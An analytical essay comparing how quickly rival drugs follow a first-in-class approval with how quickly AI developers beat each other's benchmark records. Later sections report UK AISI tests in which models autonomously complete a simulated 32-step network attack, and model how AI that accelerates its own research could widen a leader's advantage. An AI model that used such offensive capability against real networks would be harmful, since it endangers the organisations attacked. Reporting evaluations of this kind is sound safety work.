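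Rasonque, a pancreatic cancer drug from Revolution Medicines that the FDA approved in August 2026, is a recent example. According to KPBS's *FDA approves landmark pancreatic cancer drug that's shown to improve survival* (2026), the company tested it in 500 patients whose cancer had spread and no longer responded to earlier treatment. Those who took it lived for a median of 13.2 months, compared with 6.7 months on chemotherapy. A rival now knows that a trial in such patients can show longer survival. The rival may not need a genetic test to select patients, since Revolution Medicines (2026) reported that the approval covers those with or without an identified mutation in the drug's target.

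A follower still has to find its own molecule, work out the right dose, show that the drug is safe and run its own trials. The leader's success can make the last trial harder. Precision for Medicine, which sells trial services to drug companies, gives the example of sugemalimab, a cancer drug that blocks the well-known target PD-L1. Its developer had already run a Phase III trial in China. In 2022 the FDA decided that the company would need a second trial, in a diverse American population, comparing survival on sugemalimab and on an approved PD-L1 drug. The company concluded that the extra cost left it no viable way into the American market.

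A standard formula for survival trials shows why such comparisons are expensive:

deaths needed = 42 ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate on the new drug divided by the death rate on the comparison treatment. The 42 assumes two equal groups, a 5% risk of a false positive and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. Rasonque cut the risk of death by 60%, so its HR was 0.4, and about 50 deaths would have been enough to show that it beat chemotherapy. If a rival drug cut the risk by a further 20%, a trial would need about 840 deaths to show that it beat Rasonque. The rival's maker could look for an easier route, such as testing the drug in patients for whom Rasonque has stopped working. But a company that is already testing its drug against chemotherapy when the leader wins approval may avoid the larger trial, which is one more reason to start early.

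### Success on validated targets

Followers should also fail less often once the leader has shown that the target works. In the earlier example of shared risk, the first success would raise every rival's chance of success from 10% to 40%. But those numbers were invented, and real ones are hard to estimate because a target can go from unproven to proven while a drug is in development, as the H2 receptor did while Glaxo was working on Zantac.

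The available counts can give the mistaken impression that drugs for new targets succeed more often. L.E.K. Consulting's *The New Geography of Biopharma Innovation* found that about 520 of some 3,800 drug programmes that entered Phase I in 2021–25, or 14%, had a new target or a new combination of targets. *Anticancer Drugs Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 137 new cancer drugs and other first approvals, of which 53, or 39%, had a new mechanism.

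The two sources define "new" differently, however. If ten companies test drugs against the same unproven target, L.E.K. Consulting counts only the first drug to enter trials as new, while the cancer study counts whichever is approved first. The comparison therefore can't show whether validation helps. Krieger found that companies were more than twice as likely to stop a project after a rival failed on the same target and disease. This is better evidence, though indirect, because companies with their own money at stake behave as if they can learn a lot about one drug from another's result.

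### Where Chinese companies save time

*Beyond Efficiency* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), attributes the speed of Chinese drug developers to a cycle that begins with research teams studying papers and patents to learn how a competitor's drug works and what they could improve. Keymed, for example, quickly followed the first drug designed to block both TSLP and IL-13, two proteins involved in inflammation. It kept roughly level with multinational companies while designing its version to last longer in the body.

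The next step is to make and test many versions of a molecule, which is faster with plenty of chemists and cheap laboratory work. Contract laboratories do much of this work. Wu and colleagues estimate that the leading Chinese ones take 60–70% as long as their Western competitors and charge 30–50% as much. By their estimates, China is not faster at every stage of the whole process.

| Stage | China compared with the United States |
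|---|---|
| Finding a molecule | 50–70% of the time |
| Animal tests and other preparation for trials | Less than 70% of the time |
| From trial application to first patient | 1–2 months longer |
| Enrolling patients in Phase III | Less than 70% of the time |
| Accelerated review for approval | 5–6 months longer |

Some innovative drugs in China can now get permission for a trial within 30 working days, according to a Clinical Trials Arena article sponsored by a company that runs such trials. That may shorten the delay before the first patient enters a trial. China's slower final review doesn't affect the gap the Tufts researchers measured, because they counted only American approvals.

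Trials in China recruit quickly because the country has many patients, concentrated in large hospitals. But faster recruitment shortens only part of a trial. Suppose a trial needs 18 months to enrol its patients and another 12 to measure how long they survive. Recruiting three times as fast cuts the total from 30 months to 18, a reduction of only 40%, because efficiency can't shorten the 12 months of follow-up.

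A Chinese company can also use early results from home to skip a Phase I trial in the United States. *Accelerating US Oncology Drug Development Using Chinese First-in-Human Data* (Evan Wu, 2025) describes how Henlius did this with HLX43, an antibody against PD-L1 with a cell-killing drug attached. Henlius ran the first human trial entirely in China. Tumours shrank in 38% of 21 lung cancer patients at one dose level, and based on such results the company began an international Phase II trial that included American sites. The case of sugemalimab suggests that regulators are stricter about the final trial than about the first.

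### How much time this saves

McKinsey's *The emerging epicenter* gives the best-known estimate, that getting from early discovery to an application for human trials is 50 to 70% faster in China than elsewhere. "50% faster" could mean half the time or one and a half times the speed. BCG gives the same range for discovery, but as the share of the American time that China takes, which is a saving of only 30 to 50%. The table applies each reading to an American path of four years, about the middle of BCG's range for a cancer antibody with two targets.

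| Estimate | Time in China (years) | Time saved (years) |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, if it means 50–70% less time | 1.2–2.0 | 2.0–2.8 |
| McKinsey, if it means 1.5–1.7 times the speed | 2.4–2.7 | 1.3–1.6 |
| BCG | 2.0–2.8 | 1.2–2.0 |

Both firms' figures are consistent with a saving of one to two years. Some companies claim much more. *Report from China* (Li, 2025), an account by the head of an American biotech company, mentions Chinese firms that say they can produce a drug candidate based on RNA or other genetic material in nine months, perhaps a third of the usual American time.

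The next stage is the first human trial. Zercher (2026) reports in *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, that running this trial in China instead of the United States saves 12 to 18 months. He calls this a common industry benchmark and credits it to a commentary in which Evan Wu argues that Chinese trials are faster but doesn't give that number. The benchmark may also include some of the preparation that McKinsey and BCG already count, so adding the savings together could count the same time twice.

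All of these firms have commercial interests. McKinsey and BCG advise drug companies, PitchBook sells data to investors, and McKinsey's article urges investors to deepen their engagement in Asia. BCG's figures are also hard to check because they come from its own survey, interviews and analysis. A bigger problem is that none of the estimates separates the effect of being in China from the effect of being a follower. Li reported that most Chinese biotech companies still work on validated targets. If American companies work more on unproven ones, part of the difference in speed would remain even if both countries' laboratories and hospitals were equally fast.

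Suppose a Chinese rival needs ten years to develop a drug that takes a Western company 12. If the rival starts when the leader's patent application becomes public, about ten years before the first approval, it finishes at the same time as the leader. At the Western company's pace, it would finish two years behind. If it waits for Phase II results, it finishes about six years behind, and if it waits for approval, ten. Faster development can therefore erase a lead when the follower also starts early, but a follower that waits for Phase II results or approval still finishes too late to be mistaken for a parallel developer.

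### The contest over RAS

RAS proteins help control cell growth, and mutated forms drive more than 90% of pancreatic cancers. Researchers had known about the proteins for decades, but many called them "undruggable" because their structure made it hard for a drug to attach. Amgen and Mirati eventually found a way to block one mutant form. The FDA approved Amgen's Lumakras in May 2021 and Mirati's Krazati about a year and a half later, in December 2022. Rasonque blocks several forms of RAS, so it can help many patients whom the earlier drugs could not.

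The FDA (2026) announced the approval of Revolution Medicines' Rasonque on 26 August 2026. The review took only 40 days, according to BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026). KSL's *Revolution Medicines gets FDA nod for targeted pancreatic cancer drug* explained that the drug was in a new programme meant to cut reviews from the usual 10 to 12 months to as little as one or two. If a rival had applied on the same day and gone through an ordinary review, it would have reached the market nine to 11 months after Rasonque. Rapid reviews bring a breakthrough to patients sooner, but they can also lengthen the leader's time alone on the market if its rivals don't get them.

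One cancer doctor told KPBS that Rasonque had "opened doors for many other companies", but many companies were already working on rivals, and scores of experimental drugs were in development when it was approved. *China's biotech boom* (Zhang, 2026) reported on 8 July, before Revolution Medicines had applied for approval, that Chinese companies were closing the gap with their American rivals on RAS. They include GenFleet, Jacobio, Hengrui, InventisBio and D3 Bio. Part of the enthusiasm came from investment banks, which said that the market undervalued the Chinese companies' shares.

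It is harder to say how far behind the followers are. In December 2025, about eight months before Rasonque's approval, Zercher listed D3 Bio's drug as in Phase II. But that drug is for lung cancer patients with mutations in KRAS, one of the RAS genes, so it isn't a direct rival in pancreatic cancer. The answer also depends on how researchers define the class. If every drug that blocks RAS belongs to one class, Lumakras was first and the gap ended in 2022. If Rasonque's mechanism makes it the first of a new class, the gap has just begun.

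### Crowding and new targets

When several companies can follow quickly, they may all end up working on the same few targets. The fall in the share of American cancer approvals with a new mechanism, from 38% in 2009 to 12% in 2020, is only weak evidence of this. The percentages come from three of eight approvals in 2009 and seven of 57 in 2020, and *Anticancer Drugs Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. No approval in 2010 had a new mechanism, so starting a year later would turn the fall into a rise. Of the 332 approvals over the whole period, 195 were further approvals of drugs already on sale, mostly for new uses, so the declining share partly reflects companies finding more uses for the drugs they had.

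In L.E.K. Consulting's newer count of Phase I programmes, which excludes such repeat approvals, only about one in seven was the first to test its target or combination of targets in people. Fashionable areas can be extremely crowded. Li counted more than 150 Chinese companies working on in vivo CAR-T, which reprograms a patient's immune cells inside the body to attack disease, and expected most of them to fail.

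Chinese companies are also starting to develop first-in-class drugs. Their share of the programmes that L.E.K. Consulting counted as new across the United States, Europe and China rose from about 10% in 2021 to 40% in 2025. More than a third of the Chinese programmes were new combinations, which may join two targets that other companies have already validated. For example, Akeso's ivonescimab, which beat Merck's best-selling Keytruda in a Chinese lung cancer trial, blocks both PD-1 and VEGF. The FDA had approved separate drugs for each target years earlier. Li found at least a dozen start-ups pursuing biology that was newer than such combinations.

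This shift has barely reached approvals. In 2020–25 China approved 94 new cancer drugs and the United States 87, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *New Analysis Shows China Has Outpaced the U.S*. But 30 of the American approvals were first in their class worldwide, compared with six of the Chinese ones, according to Eglovitch's (2026) report on the same research, *Study*. Approvals come long after first trials, so these figures mostly reflect targets companies chose many years ago.

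### Keeping targets secret

Some Western investors now advise companies to hide what they are working on. In January 2025 Alexis Borisy, who founds and invests in biotech companies, told BioPharma Dive that start-ups developing first-in-class drugs should not publish papers, present at scientific meetings or put up posters. He also suggested making the first patent filing as hard to understand as possible. He said a company should "assume it has launched a thousand ships" after any disclosure. In 2020 Borisy had himself started a company, EQRx, to sell cheaper Chinese versions of approved drugs in the United States, but the plan failed when the FDA questioned trials from a single country.

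No one seems to have measured whether secrecy lengthens a lead. It can help only if rivals would otherwise have acted on the disclosure, and many choose their targets from published university research that no company controls. Secrecy is also least useful against the closest rivals. In the earlier model of two companies, delaying the rival by two years adds only about six months to the average gap if both would have started on the same day, but almost two years if the rival was already five years behind. A rival could also cancel out the delay by developing its drug two years faster.

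Secrecy may make it harder for a small company to raise money. Evan Wu points out that investors are much more willing to fund a cancer drug once it has good results in people. The company also can't keep its drug secret for long once its patent application and trials become public.

One possible test is the change in late 2000 that ended the secrecy of most American patent applications. If secrecy delays rivals, they should have started work sooner after the change. But drug companies usually seek patents in several countries, and foreign offices were already publishing many of the same applications, so the effect might be too small to detect.

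Other companies work with the followers. BioPharma Dive cites an estimate that about a third of the experimental drugs large drug companies license now come from China, up from 10–12% in 2020–22. The Daily Upside's *Asia Has Become 'Epicenter' of Prescription Drug Innovation* reported a 2025 deal in which AstraZeneca offered Jacobio $100 million upfront and up to $1.9 billion in later payments for a drug already in trials. A Western company that is behind on a target can narrow the gap by licensing a drug instead of starting from scratch.

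The industry is divided over whether the American government should step in, according to Axios' *Biopharma divides over China response* (2026). Kolchinsky and Cameron argue in *The paradox of biotech protectionism* (2026) that banning collaboration with Chinese companies would slow American patients' access to new medicines and hand leadership to European drug makers. They work for the investment firm RA Capital, so they too have a stake in the outcome. Li found that Chinese start-ups were already working on many of the targets on his list, so he switched his company to projects he thought others could not easily take up.

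## How quickly AI developers match each other's first results

In AI, the nearest equivalent of a validated target is a capability or training method that one developer has shown to work. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, rivals learned that a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, could perform at that level, but OpenAI told them little about how it had built the model. When it released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it also described the general method. Both announcements removed a doubt, much as Black's lecture did for Glaxo, but rivals still had to build their own models.

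AI models have no approval date, so the lag has to be measured another way. The simplest is to count the time from when one developer releases a model with a record score to when a different developer releases one that scores higher. Like the Tufts measure, this compares finishing dates without accounting for when anyone started.

### A common scale

Records need a scale, and no single test works for long. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, and within a few years the best models often get nearly everything on it right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. In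 the standard form of such a model, the expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the results it has. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

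The formula also shows why old benchmarks stop being useful. Suppose a is 0.2. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130, a model with a capability of 150 would score 98% and one with a capability of 160 would score 99.8%, a difference that is hard to distinguish from noise. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155, the same two models would score 27% and 73%. If Epoch ran short of hard benchmarks, followers would seem to have caught up simply because the tests could no longer separate them from the leader.

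The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distance between two scores on the index, like the distance between two IQ scores, depends on modelling assumptions. This matters little here, because the lag depends only on which model scored higher. The post's more serious objection is that benchmark performance gives a distorted picture of general capability. A rival could therefore pass GPT-4 on the index and still be worse at much of what people used GPT-4 for.

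### How long records lasted

Epoch AI has published scores and release dates for AI models. As of 1 September 2026, eighteen of these models had set a record, starting with GPT-4. For each one, the table shows the first model from another developer to beat it and the number of days between the two releases.

| Record-setting model | Developer | Released | First rival to beat it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
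| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | April 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | o1-mini | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
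| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | o3 | 16 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 |
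| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | None by 1 September | At least 84 |

The median lag before another developer matches a first result is 96 days, compared with a few years for recent drug classes. This median counts Claude Fable 5 as not yet matched, the way a survival analysis counts a drug that has no rival yet.

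The list starts with one very long lead, GPT-4's 352 days, and shows no clear trend afterwards. The median lag was 78 days for the six records set in 2024 and 103 days for the seven set in 2025, and the 2026 figures are no lower overall. Comparing only GPT-4, GPT-5 (103 days) and GPT-5.5 Pro (47 days) would wrongly suggest that the lag is shrinking, as it did for drugs. The index doesn't cover models released before 2023, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was unusual or typical of its time. The lags also overlap, and one model, Gemini 3 Pro, ended four of them.

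These figures are upper limits on the time rivals took to match a record, because they count the days until a rival beat it, and a rival could have matched it earlier. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days, but o3's lag is listed as 216 days because no model from outside OpenAI beat it until Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 fell 0.09 points short of GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days. Both gaps are far smaller than the margin of error, which is about two points either way. In the scores Epoch published in June, Grok 4 was level with o3 and Opus 4.6 was ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro. Counting both as matches lowers the median to 84 days. A model that Epoch never scored could also have matched a record sooner.

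But some of the wins are as doubtful as the near misses. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points. The first rival to beat GPT-4 by more than two points was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 464 days after it. So the measured lag for a single model can easily be wrong by months, though the estimate of a typical lag of roughly three months is more reliable.

### Changes of lead

A more widely quoted figure is how often the top model changes. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after GPT-4, from February 2024 through June 2026, and found that each stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The longest stay after GPT-4's was that of o1, at 98 days. (The September data put it at 104, because they date Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later.)

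Claude Fable 5 was just behind GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch's June scores and is just ahead in the September scores. Even with this new leader, the September scores still give 17 changes of leader, so one earlier leader must have dropped out when Epoch recalculated. The median time in the lead is 49 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* said the lead had changed hands 17 times, which makes the contest sound more even than it was. In the September data, only nine of those changes passed the lead to another developer, and in the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI held the record for 1,020 of the 1,183 days (86%) between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

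A model typically stays at the top for only about half as long as a rival takes to catch up, because developers often beat their own records first. OpenAI's records lasted a median of 104 days before another developer beat them, but OpenAI had often released something better by then. Between April and November 2025 it released o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and no rival beat any of them until the end of that period. An AI developer that keeps improving its models this way can be ahead most of the time, even if rivals beat each of its records within a few months. A drug company can't do this, because its drug stays the same molecule for as long as it is on sale.

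More recent evidence comes from a different index, run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. On 1 September it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had taken the lead with a score of 66, five points above the best models from OpenAI and xAI. By 9 September, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra had tied Fable 5.1 on the index. Artificial Analysis had revised the index in between, so the tie doesn't prove that Astra gained exactly five points on OpenAI's previous best. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

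### Results that come before releases

A release date shows when customers could first use a model, which may be long after its developer knew what it could do. According to Epoch's June data, OpenAI first published o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. No rival beat o3 until 216 days after its release, or 333 days after it was first published. OpenAI must have had the result before announcing it, so even the December date is later than the result itself.

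Followers also delay releasing their models. The same data give 17 February 2025 as the date for xAI's Grok 3, but 9 April as the release date of the version that Epoch scored. If the leader and the follower wait equally long, the delays cancel out, as equal approval delays did for drugs. The measured lag is distorted when one waits longer than the other. A leader that spends months testing a model for safety before release will seem to have had a shorter lead than it did.

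An index built from released models can miss the most advanced model in existence. Epoch's June data, for example, list an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview without a score or a release date.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models that write out a long series of steps before answering. OpenAI said it had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also said that accuracy kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. Rivals therefore learned that the method worked and roughly what it was, but OpenAI hid the models' full reasoning from users and did not publish the details of how it trained them.

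The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, ahead of o1-preview at 135.8 and o1-mini at 136.6. It did not match the full o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model available at the time, which had come out in December and scored 142.7. DeepSeek did not pass that score until the end of September 2025, 286 days after o1's release.

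Some of DeepSeek's work predated OpenAI's announcement. In February 2024, DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. It also needed a strong general model to train, and it released that model, DeepSeek-V3, on 26 December 2024. DeepSeek had been releasing general models for more than a year, so it would probably have released V3 even without o1.

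The announcement could have prompted the decision to apply far more reinforcement learning to such a model. DeepSeek released a preview called R1-Lite on 20 November, 69 days after o1-preview. Once the general model existed, the remaining step took fairly little computation. Epoch estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train and that R1 took 3.5 × 10²⁴ in total, so turning V3 into R1 added less than a tenth.

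DeepSeek hasn't said when it decided to build R1, and the lag doesn't show whether it started before OpenAI's announcement. With drugs, a short gap shows that the rival had started before the first approval. But an AI company with a general model and a suitable algorithm could have started after the announcement and still finished within 130 days.

Google reached the same level at almost the same time. It published its first Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model on 19 December 2024. The version it released on 21 January 2025, the day after R1, scored 136.2. That is only slightly above o1-preview and slightly below o1-mini, so the margin of error could put it on either side. Still, Google can't have copied R1 in a day. Google and DeepSeek had both known for four months that OpenAI's approach worked, and both had begun relevant research before that. This looks like the pattern in drugs, where several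 companies respond to the same public evidence, although here the evidence was a competitor's product.

On 27 December 2024, the day after DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works" and extremely hard to do something new and risky without knowing whether it will work. He didn't name anyone, and he has an obvious interest in stressing how hard it is to go first, since OpenAI usually does. But David Jack had said much the same about histamine, where he was the follower.

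### The 32-step network test

An index may not show how quickly rivals match one specific and possibly dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs an exercise called "The Last Ones", in which a model tries to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's computer network by itself.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. Less than a month later, on 30 April, the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten, according to *Axios' OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

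Mythos and GPT-5.5 are a much clearer case of parallel development than R1. Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so OpenAI had at most three weeks to react, far too little time to plan, train and test a leading model. Celebrex and Vioxx were also developed in parallel.

The scores of three and two don't show which model was better. If both had a true success rate of 25%, two and three would be the most likely results in ten runs. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on AISI's hardest set of shorter tasks, averaging 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, averaged 52.4% and came out only seven weeks before GPT-5.5.

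Small samples also make it less certain which model was first. A model that could complete the attack one time in ten would still fail all ten runs 35% of the time, so an earlier model might have been capable of it but failed by chance. The Decoder reported that models completed more steps when AISI let them generate more text, and that performance had not levelled off even for the best. The simulated network also had no active defenders or security monitoring, so a model that matches Mythos Preview on this test may not match it in an attack on a real company.

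The tie didn't last long. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, compared with three for GPT-5.5. If the models were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The stronger evidence is that the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten runs, which no model had done before. OpenAI had matched one first result within a month, but by then it had another to match. Anthropic had improved the model without giving it a new name, so a list of release dates would miss this progress.

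### Open-weight models

A separate measure is how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as the leading one. Most leading developers keep their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, on their own computers and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models on Epoch's index by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which suggests a longer lag. Record scores on the index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months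 of progress.

Individual cases also vary a lot. The open-weight model R1 passed OpenAI's first reasoning models after 130 days. But open-weight models took 497 days to pass GPT-4, which Meta's Llama 3.1-405B did in July 2024, and eight months to pass GPT-5, in April 2026. Four months may be right as an average for early 2026, but it would have been a poor prediction for GPT-4 or GPT-5.

The open-weight lag overlaps with the lag between the US and China, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that American developers had set every record on its index since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. R1, the most famous example of a Chinese company catching up, took 130 days, which is near the bottom of that range.

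## How far the drug record bears on a lead in AI

The second drug in a class now usually arrives a few years after the first, and another developer usually beats a record-setting AI model within about three months. These lags measure how long a leader stayed ahead, but not what it gained. For drugs, researchers have measured how much being ahead added to sales.

### What being first was worth

In *Pharma's first-to-market advantage*, a study for the consulting firm McKinsey, Cha and Yu (2014) examined 492 drug launches in 131 classes from 1986 to 2012. Ten years after the first launch in a class, the first drug had about 40% of the class's sales on average, six percentage points more than if all the drugs in the class had sold equally. It was the market leader in fewer than half of the classes.

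The first drug led fewer than half of the classes, but many classes had three or more drugs. Given the number of drugs in each class, the first would have led about a third of the classes if the order of arrival made no difference. Being first therefore helped only modestly, and arriving fifth was hardly worse than arriving second.

Cha and Yu found that a lead of three years or more gave the first drug a fairly sizable advantage, and they called a lead of a year or less "meaningless". Most median gaps since 1985 are between 2.3 and 4.7 years, so a typical first-in-class drug now has a lead close to that three-year mark. The advantage also depended on company size. Large drug companies that launched first got more than ten points above an equal split of the market, while smaller ones ended up below it.

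These are correlations, and a long lead may partly result from a strong drug discouraging rivals. Cha and Yu also left out drugs that sold less than $100 million a year or never had a competitor. They report that the first drug's advantage rose from five points for launches before 2000 to ten for later launches, which they attribute to growing obstacles for me-too drugs. But a class that began in 2006 would not have reached its tenth year when they published, so the newer figure must depend on forecasts or on classes from only the first few years of the later period.

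A short lead is worth so little partly because the later drug may be better. About a third of follow-on drugs earned a priority rating from the FDA. DiMasi and Paquette found that in classes with at least four follow-on drugs, about half of the follow-ons with priority ratings were the fourth or later to arrive. A company can therefore reach the market several years after the first and still bring out a drug that the FDA expects to improve on the earlier one.

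Lichtenberg and Philipson (2002), in *The Dual Effects of Intellectual Property Regulations*, used sales to Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to estimate that rival patented drugs cut the value of a new drug at least as much as generics did, and perhaps much more. Rivals arrive earlier than generics, and companies value early income more than late income. Ten years after approval, the average drug still had fewer than two makers, but its class had grown from about 25 drugs to 31.

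Lichtenberg and Philipson illustrate this with a company that discounts future income by 5% a year and loses another 15% of its profit each year to rival drugs. The share of a permanent patent's value that it gets from a 17-year patent is:

share = 1 − (0.95 × 0.85)¹⁷ ≈ 97%

Extending the patent to 20 years would add little more than 1% to its value, compared with about 10% if there were no rivals. Legal protection against copies is worth much less when customers can switch to a different product.

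The study's drug classes are as broad as "antihistamines", so its measure of competition includes many older drugs as well as direct rivals. Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Merck helped fund the study, and drug companies benefit from evidence that a patent gives little monopoly power.

Suppose a first-in-class drug has 12 years of patent-protected sales, with the same sales every year and a 5% annual discount rate. The company would earn almost 90% of the discounted total before a direct rival appeared if the rival took 10.2 years to arrive, but about 13% if it took 1.2 years. Real sales start slowly, so the 13% figure is probably too high.

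On Cha and Yu's scale, AI's median lag of 96 days would be meaningless. But that scale comes from drugs, which companies sell unchanged for a decade or more, whereas AI developers often replace a model within months, so a three-month lead could be a large part of a model's useful life. The drug figures still show that a company can be first and lose most of the market, and that a company's size and experience can outweigh a rival's short head start.

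### How AI development differs

A drug's first rival is unlikely to arrive within a year or two unless its development began before the first drug was approved. Regulators don't make AI developers wait through a decade of trials, so a short lag, like R1's, doesn't show when the follower started.

The arithmetic of close races does apply to AI. If two developers start together and their finishing times each have a standard deviation of about 100 days, the median gap between their finishes is 96 days. Luck alone could therefore explain the typical AI lag.

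Drug companies also have to reveal more than AI developers do, through patents and trial registries. An AI developer can keep a method secret, although it then has no legal right to stop a rival that works it out independently. Requiring AI developers to disclose their methods on the patent system's timetable would not help followers much, because patent offices usually publish an application after 18 months, which is longer than any lead in the AI data, including GPT-4's.

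A more important difference is that an AI developer can benefit from a model before releasing it. The developer can use the model to write its own software and run its own experiments, while an unapproved drug earns nothing from patients, however well it works. The measured lags start when customers can use a model, so they could miss the period when a lead is most useful to the developer.

Chips and money limit who can follow the leader in AI. A small company can enter a drug class by hiring contract laboratories or licensing a molecule, but training a leading AI model requires an enormous amount of computing hardware. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5. A developer without enough computing power can't make up the shortfall in three months,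 even if it knows exactly what the leader did.

The lag in AI is therefore between a few well-funded companies. It could grow quickly if chips became scarcer or if only one developer could afford the next generation of models. The drug data show little about this risk, because the number of companies able to develop drugs was growing while the lag shrank.

### When AI speeds up its successor

Tagamet brought Smith Kline money for research, and the knowledge behind it was useful, though rivals had much of that knowledge too. But the drug itself did not help the company's chemists find their next molecule. An AI system that can do AI research might help build its successor, so its owner could pull further ahead even during a short lead.

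How much further depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose that it doubles every four months, measured for example by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The leader's advantage over a follower is then:

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 122 days, a 47-day lead multiplies that length by 2^(47/122), or about 1.3. When the follower's model can do tasks that take a person ten hours, the leader's can do tasks that take 13.

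Now suppose AI research becomes ten times faster once a developer's own model reaches a certain level. The leader reaches it first and makes 470 days' worth of ordinary progress in the 47 days before the follower does, so its advantage grows to a factor of about 14. The follower speeds up too when it reaches that level, but it stays 47 days behind, a gap now equal to 470 days of ordinary progress. Unless something else changes, the leader keeps its fourteenfold advantage.

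If every developer speeds up on the same day instead, perhaps because they can all buy access to the same model, the follower closes the remaining gap ten times faster. The lag shrinks from 47 days to about five, and the advantage stays at 1.3. The table also shows both cases for the median lag and for GPT-4's lead.

| Lead at today's pace | Advantage at today's pace | If each developer speeds up only on reaching the level itself | If all speed up on the same day |
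|---|---|---|---|
| 47 days | 1.3 | 14 | 1.3, with a lag of 5 days |
| 96 days | 1.7 | About 235 | 1.7, with a lag of 10 days |
| 352 days | 7.4 | About half a billion | 7.4, with a lag of 35 days |

The half-billion figure is absurd, so the formula can't hold for long. Progress would run into limits such as chip supply or the time experiments take. A factor of 14 is also less impressive than it sounds, since it equals a lead of about 15 months at today's pace. GPT-4 led by almost a year, and that didn't give OpenAI control of much beyond the chatbot market.

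Followers can prevent most of the damage without matching the leader's speed. If they work only twice as fast as before while the leader works ten times as fast, they reach the critical level in about 24 days instead of 47, and the leader's advantage is 3.8 instead of 14. So even a weaker research tool that followers can buy or download would make a large difference.

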